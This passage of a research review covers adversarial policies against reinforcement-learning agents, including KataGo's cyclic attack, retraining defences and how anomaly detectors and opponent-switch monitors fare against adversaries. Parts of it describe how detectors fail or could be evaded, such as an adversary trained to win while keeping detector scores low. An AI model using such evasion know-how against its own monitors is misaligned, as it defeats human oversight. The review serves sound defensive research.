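The passing trick depends on an unusual scoring rule, and it stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues also blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost every game, which confirmed that KataGo had been losing because it passed.

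They then trained a new adversary against this defended version and found a more serious weakness. The "cyclic" adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Amateurs can beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from its games and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

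### Retraining against a known adversary

One defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beat it. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut the adversary's win rate from 86% to about 10%, but the victim could no longer play well against a normal opponent. Training against both kinds of opponent largely prevented this, although the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 47% to 57%.

Gleave and colleagues then repeated their attack on the retrained victims. The new adversaries won at least as often as the original one had, and they also beat the original victim. Unlike the original adversary, they won by lying in the runner's way and tripping it. Gleave and colleagues saw this as hopeful because the retrained victims seemed harder to confuse without physical contact.

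How well retraining works also depends on which adversary the victim trains against. In Kick and Defend, the original victim won only 10% of games against the strongest adversary of Bui and colleagues. It won 31% after training against Gleave and colleagues' adversary, and 91% after training against the strongest adversary. The strongest adversary had trained against the original victim, so these figures apply to an attacker that does not adapt. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies settings with more than two parties and reports that the robustness of retrained victims collapsed once the attackers retrained as well.

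Czempin and Gleave suspected that victims were meeting too few kinds of opponent. Self-play can settle into a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change of strategy but a very different opponent could still win. They trained victims against populations of opponents in Simple Push and in Laser Tag, a grid game. In Laser Tag, an adversary started beating an ordinary self-play victim after, on average, less than 60% as many training steps as the victim had. Training victims against 20 to 80 opponents raised that figure, though the results were noisy. Training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much computation as self-play for the same number of victim steps. In Simple Push, using more than two opponents brought no significant further benefit.

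### Do defended Go programs hold up?

KataGo's developers began retraining it against the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each. In the second defence, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

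| Defended program | New adversary | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
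| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which is new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but a program that has learned to defend against one often fails against another.

The transformer result is evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause programs to overlook large rings. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likelier cause, since a program that only plays itself has little reason to explore such positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that alternates the two designs. It lowered the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%, but on a fixed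 set of 24 games that the original cyclic adversary had played. Tseng and colleagues found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against, so this is weak evidence of how the network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5% of the victim's training computation, but more training barely improved its 4% win rate when the victim searched more deeply. The defender also needed a lot of computation, mostly to find new attacks. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries used 18 times as much as the victims. Tseng and colleagues suggest finding ways to generate varied attacks with less computation, or updating the victim while adversaries are still learning to exploit it. The second option would remove the frozen target that the method depends on.

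## Do detectors of tampering also notice the unusual states that adversarial policies produce?

The victim of an adversarial policy receives accurate observations. Most tampering detectors look for observations that conflict with a reference, such as the previous frame, the laws of motion or the usual shape of the policy's cost function. An adversarial policy can win without causing any of these conflicts. Some detectors may still respond because the victim ends up in unfamiliar states, but many harmless events also put an agent in such states.

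There is little direct evidence. The studies that introduced visual foresight, the curvature test, PEDM, AD³ and Xiong and colleagues' autoencoders tested them on tampered observations, sensor faults or changed physics, but not on adversarial policies. The closest measurement is Gleave and colleagues' comparison of activation likelihoods. For the other detectors, we can only infer the answer from how they work.

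### What counts as normal for each detector

| Detector | What counts as normal | Likely response to an adversarial policy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual foresight | The policy acts alike on the predicted and the observed frame | None, if the predictor anticipates the opponent | Inferred |
| Physics residual, as in PEDM | Each reading follows from the last one and the agent's action | Small for the victim's own body, sometimes large for the opponent's | Inferred |
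| Curvature test | The policy's cost curves as it does in clean play | No clear expectation | Inferred |
| Density of activations | Activations resemble those from games with a normal opponent | Alarm, but a random opponent causes one too | Measured |
| Uncertainty of the policy or its values | The value estimates agree, or the policy strongly prefers one action | Alarm, unless the victim is confidently wrong | Inferred from tests without an opponent |
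| Action patterns, as in AD³ | The victim follows its usual habits | Alarm once the victim's behaviour changes | Inferred |
| Rewards or win rate | Results match expectations | Alarm after the victim starts losing | Inferred from tests with other opponents |

For a physics-based detector, much depends on whether the dynamics model takes the opponent's action as an input. If it takes only the victim's action $a_\nu$, it learns an average over what the opponent might do:

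$$T_\nu(s'|s,a_\nu) = \sum_{a_\alpha} \pi_\alpha(a_\alpha|s)\,T(s'|s,a_\nu,a_\alpha)$$

Here $\pi_\alpha$ is the policy of the opponents in the detector's training data. An adversary leaves the physics $T$ unchanged but replaces $\pi_\alpha$, so $T_\nu$ changes. This affects the detector in the same way as a change in the environment, such as new wind. A model that also receives the opponent's action can learn $T$, so the residual stays small even when the opponent behaves very strangely. In Go the residual would be zero, because the rules determine the next position given both moves.

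Even a model that does not use the opponent's action may miss the change. Suppose a normal opponent steps left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and an adversary always steps right. If left is −1 and right is +1, a bell curve fitted to the normal opponent has a mean of −0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so a step to the right is three standard deviations out. PEDM draws 1,000 samples and scores the step by its distance to the closest one. At least one sample usually lands near +1, so the score stays low. The evidence is in the run of moves, because a normal opponent whose steps were independent would step right ten times in a row about once in ten billion attempts.

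The residual for the victim's own body could also rise because the runner has started to fall, which is a less useful signal. A model trained on upright running may predict badly during a fall, whatever its cause, and by then the attack has already worked.

The theory behind the curvature test does not apply to adversarial policies. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's proposition assumes that the attacker adjusts the observation until it reaches a local minimum of a cost. The attacker behind an adversarial policy instead adjusts the weights of its own network, and the game then determines what the victim sees. This process does not limit how steeply the victim's cost can curve downward at those observations. There is therefore no theoretical reason to expect the test to flag them, though it might still flag some, because the victim's network may respond oddly to unfamiliar input and the test flags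 both unusually high and unusually low scores.

AD³ would respond only if the victim's actions changed enough. A runner that stumbles probably moves its joints in unusual ways, so its actions might reveal the attack. When the first Go adversary tricked KataGo into passing, that single move at the end lost the game, so a detector that needs hundreds of actions would have had no time to react.

### Uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity

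Sedlmeier (2019), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed using an agent's epistemic uncertainty to flag states unlike those in training. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind that more data would reduce, so it should be high in situations where the agent has little training data.

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured it with a network that has ten output heads. The heads share their hidden layers but make separate estimates $Q_k$ of an action's value. The score is the variance of those estimates:

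$$U(s,a) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\big(Q_k(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

Training makes the heads' outputs more similar in situations the agent meets often, but they can still differ in other situations. The detector raises an alarm when $U$ exceeds its average over the training data by more than one standard deviation. If the clean scores followed a normal distribution, this rule would flag about 16% of them.

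The group changed two environments after training. In a small grid world, they moved the start and the goal closer together and eventually past each other. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft must land on a pad, they moved the pad from the upper left towards the lower right. The F1 score in the grid world rose from 0.674 for the mildest change to 0.958 for a much larger one, and in LunarLander it reached 0.903. A version that estimated uncertainty with dropout was unreliable, scoring from 0.02 to 0.74 in the grid world and at most 0.48 in LunarLander.

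The lowest grid-world score is weaker than it looks, because a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 0.667 if half the test samples came from the changed environment. The high scores for large changes are more convincing, and the agent's return also fell as the ten-head network's uncertainty rose. In these tests, the detector flagged situations that the agent handled badly, but nobody had chosen those situations to exploit the agent.

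Policies that output action probabilities allow a cheaper score, the entropy of those probabilities:

$$H(\pi(s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

High entropy in a policy's action probabilities might signal an unfamiliar state, because training tends to lower the entropy in familiar ones. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for three actions give an entropy of 0.64, while equal probabilities give 1.10. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, using CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. They trained each agent on four levels and then showed it new ones. Eight of the 40 training runs produced a policy good enough to test.

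The fully trained policies were poor detectors, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.76. Snapshots saved after the first training update did better, at 0.71 to 0.78, which is surprising because the method relies on what the agent has learned. After one update, a policy has learned almost nothing about which actions are good, so its entropy probably reflects what the levels look like more than how well the agent can play them.

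Neither score reliably detects an adversarial policy, because a victim can be confident and wrong. KataGo was confident of winning shortly before the cyclic adversary captured its stones. That confidence was one program's estimate of the result, not agreement within an ensemble, but it shows that a network can stay confident in an unfamiliar position. An ensemble can fail in a similar way if its members share the same training data and make the same mistake. Haider and colleagues suspected this was why disagreement between their dynamics models was a poor score.

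Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) are more positive about ensembles in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They changed the physics of some environments and corrupted the observations in others, and ensembles gave the best and most consistent results of the three uncertainty methods they tried. Both findings can be true, since an ensemble's usefulness depends on what its members predict and how much their errors differ.

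### What benchmarks of changed dynamics suggest

An adversary may look like a change in dynamics to a detector that ignores the opponent's action. If so, results on changed dynamics roughly indicate how well such a detector would notice an adversary. Danesh and Fern list the behaviour of other actors among the reasons an environment might change after deployment, but their benchmark includes no other actors. It covers four kinds of sensor fault, wind from either side, altered gravity, and altered bodies or engines.

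Averaged over four prediction methods, the AUC was 0.92–0.96 for sensor faults across the seven tasks, but only 0.77–0.83 for changed dynamics. The changes that were harder to detect also did more damage. In LunarLander, the agent's average reward fell from 214 to 124–186 with a faulty sensor, and to 81–118 with changed dynamics. Predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead made slow sensor drift easier to detect but did not help with changed dynamics.

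With a CUSUM rule, the detectors raised an alarm an average of about five to seven steps after the change. They also raised false alarms on 9% to 18% of clean steps, a rate that Danesh and Fern say must fall by orders of magnitude. The researchers left out changes that made the agent fail immediately, because such failures are trivial to detect. An adversarial policy can make a runner fall within seconds, so a detector could easily notice the fall, but too late to prevent it.

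*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a more recent benchmark, separates the kinds of change further by comparing eight detectors on nine anomalies in LunarLander. The table shows seven of the anomalies, each with the detector that had the highest AUC. The fourth column gives the false positive rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the abnormal steps. The last column uses the detector's own threshold, and a value of 334 means that the detector never raised an alarm.

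| Anomaly | Best detector | AUC | False positive rate | Average steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every reading | Statistics over a time window | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | Density | 0.997 | 1% | 0 |
| Every movement exaggerated | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Engine repeats one action | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Movements gradually exaggerated | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
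| Readings arrive late | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

The stuck engine is the closest of these to an adversarial policy, because the spacecraft actually reaches the odd positions it reports and its policy did not steer it there. A density detector separated these states from normal ones fairly well, but at a threshold that caught 95% of them, it would also have flagged half of all clean steps. The last row resembles an opponent that interferes only at chosen moments, and no detector did much better than guessing in that case.

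Mittag and colleagues also show that such a test can easily give misleading results. One detector, which measures how quickly nearby trajectories move apart, had an AUC of 0.81 on runs in which nothing was wrong, because its score rose towards the end of an episode and the anomalies also came late. When they compared each abnormal step with a clean step at the same time, the detector's average AUC over the nine anomalies was 0.54. A test on adversarial policies would need the same control, since victims tend to fall late in a game. The benchmark covers one policy in one environment, with 20 episodes per anomaly, and Mittag and colleagues present the results as a demonstration.

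### Does the observation fit, and is the state familiar?

The table groups most of these cases by whether the state is common in training and whether the observation fits the environment's dynamics. States that are common in training are in the first column, and observations that fit the dynamics are in the first row.

| | State typical of training | State rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| Observation fits the dynamics | Ordinary play, illusory attacks | Adversarial policies, harmless novelty |
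| Observation conflicts with the dynamics | Small perturbations | Failed sensors, crude false images |

A residual detector checks whether observations match the predicted dynamics, and a density detector checks whether they are unusual. Running both would show which of these properties the observations have, but could not separate cases that share the same properties. It could not tell an illusory attack from ordinary play, or an adversarial policy from a clumsy but harmless opponent, which also looked alike in Gleave and colleagues' likelihoods.

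Small perturbations belong in their cell only if "typical" describes the game state that the image shows, because the exact pattern of pixels may not appear in any training frame. A universal perturbation can also belong one row higher if the predictor carries it into its predictions.

Delayed readings are also hard to detect. Each shows a state the spacecraft was in a few steps earlier, so it looks typical, and the readings follow one another naturally. They conflict only with the agent's latest actions. This may explain why PEDM, which takes the action as an input, detected them better than the other detectors did, though still poorly.

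An attacker can also change the true state of the environment before the agent starts. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies this attack in Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook and serve soup. The attacker could make up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The players could have made the same changes, and the agent observed the changed state accurately.

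The attacker chose the changes by recording normal games and using the policy's gradient to estimate how much each change would reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. It left out changes that already occurred often in the recordings. In one kitchen, the average score of an agent trained by self-play fell from 549.5 to 4.9.

This attack belongs with adversarial policies in the table, although its method is closer to a pixel attack. Wang and Liu did not test a detector. A frame predictor would not detect the onion, because it is there from the first frame and doesn't move. The curvature proposition doesn't apply either, because the attacker, although it used gradients, chose from a short list of objects and never searched for a local minimum. A density detector might respond, and its alarms would be useful here even without an attacker, since placing objects at random cut the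 score to 23.5. The value of a novelty alarm depends on how well the policy copes with novelty. Unfamiliar kitchens were nearly always bad for this agent, whereas most unfamiliar opponents were harmless to Gleave and colleagues' runner.

Natural-looking image changes, like those in Korkmaz's 2023 study, fit the table worst. If the whole screen becomes brighter, the pixels are unusual, but the game state is still typical, and each frame after the first bright one agrees with the frame before it. An attacker who brightens the image is tampering with it, but a camera at midday could produce the same pixels in a genuine observation. No test on the image alone can tell these cases apart, because they differ only in what caused the brightness.

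Gleave and colleagues rewarded their adversarial policies only for winning, so nothing discouraged the policies from reaching strange states. An adaptive attacker could subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the victim's detector gave a high score, so that training would favour ways of winning that look ordinary. Such an adversary might win less often, and the drop in its win rate would be a good measure of how useful the detector is.

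### Has the opponent changed its strategy?

Some researchers monitor the opponent instead of the victim's observations. They usually want the agent to adapt to a rival or teammate that changes its plan, but the same monitoring might reveal an adversarial policy.

Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, assume that the agent has a list of policies the other player might follow and can see its actions. For each policy $\pi$ on the list, the method keeps a running error. If the other player takes action $a$, the error grows by $1 - \pi(a|s)$, so unlikely actions add more. The method then subtracts an allowance

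$$d = \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i) + (1-\alpha)\frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of action $i$ under $\pi$ and $n$ is the number of actions. The sum is the average error if the player really follows $\pi$. The last fraction is the average error if it picks actions at random. The running error cannot fall below zero, and the method detects a switch when the error of the assumed policy reaches a threshold. This is close to the CUSUM rule, with an allowance that changes from state to state.

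If a policy assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to three actions and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the allowance is 0.37. The likely action lowers the running error by 0.17, and an unlikely one raises it by 0.53. If a player switched to one of the unlikely actions, the running error would reach a threshold of 3 in six steps.

The test used a grid world in which two predators had to catch two prey. One predator changed its target every 100 steps, and the other had to work out which prey its partner was chasing. The second predator's average reward was 90.0 with the switch detector, compared with 60.1 for an agent trained with PPO without one. These rewards show that tracking the partner helps, but they don't measure the detector's error rates. The task was also easy, since the partner had only two possible policies, both on the list, and was not trying to hide anything.

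An adversarial policy would probably match none of the policies on such a list, so all their running errors would rise, which could serve as an alarm. The published method would instead pick the known policy with the lowest error and respond to that. Mridul and colleagues leave unforeseen policies to future work.

Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, allow for opponents with unknown strategies. Their agent uses the results of its games to infer which known strategy it faces. If its win rate over recent games drops below a threshold (70% in their experiments), it concludes that the strategy is new and starts to learn a response. They prove that the agent eventually identifies any known strategy, but the proof does not cover new ones. In a simple soccer game, the agent won 98% to 99.8% of its games against three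 kinds of opponent that used known strategies. When an opponent switched to an unknown strategy after 200 games, the agent detected the change and eventually learned to beat it.

A falling win rate can separate an adversarial policy from harmless novelty better than density or uncertainty can, because a strange opponent that keeps losing does not trigger an alarm. But the victim has to lose first. Gleave and colleagues' runner won 53% of its games against a normal opponent and 14% against the adversary. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the runner wins at most two of its last ten games. If the games were independent, it would detect the adversary in 85% of ten-game series and raise a false alarm in 4% of series against the normal opponent. The runner would lose an average of 8.6 games in each series against the adversary, which may be acceptable in a board game but not for a car. A strong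 but honest opponent would also set off the alarm.

### What should the agent do after an alarm?

An agent can replace a frame it flags as false with a prediction, but if the frame was true, this replaces an accurate observation with a false one. The replacement could still help against Gleave and colleagues' adversary, because the runner won 99% of those games when it could not see its opponent. If a detector hid the opponent from the start in 80% of games against the adversary and 10% of normal games, the runner would win 82% of games against the adversary and 50% against a normal opponent. But an adversary could exploit this by lying down until the alarm sounded and then standing up to block. The runner wins only 22% of its games against a normal blocker that it can't see.

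A planning agent can search more deeply when a position looks unfamiliar. A false alarm then only adds computing time, so even an imprecise density score might be good enough to trigger the search. Results in Go suggest that extra search works against some attacks, since a little search stopped KataGo from passing too early, but even a deep search did not protect it from the cyclic adversary.

Another option is to fall back on a simpler policy that the designer trusts. Danesh and Fern describe a 2020 system by Rotman and colleagues that switches to a safe, hand-designed policy when the agent becomes too uncertain about its observations, actions or values. Unlike a fallback used during tampering, this policy receives accurate observations. It still has to suit the task, because dropping to the ground can save a draw in Sumo, but stopping before the finish line loses a race.

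The lasting remedy is a policy that can handle the unusual state. Wang and Liu found that ordinary retraining can fail, because an agent that scores almost nothing in a changed kitchen has no rewards to learn from. They first trained a copy of the agent to act in changed kitchens roughly as the original had acted in the normal one, then continued with reinforcement learning in a mixture of normal and changed kitchens. The retrained agent scored 248 under attack in the kitchen where the self-play agent had scored 4.9, and its score without an attack rose to 612. An agent trained from varied starting positions scored 114 under attack. One trained to resist small changes to its observations scored only 25, so robustness to tampering gave it little protection against a real change in the kitchen.
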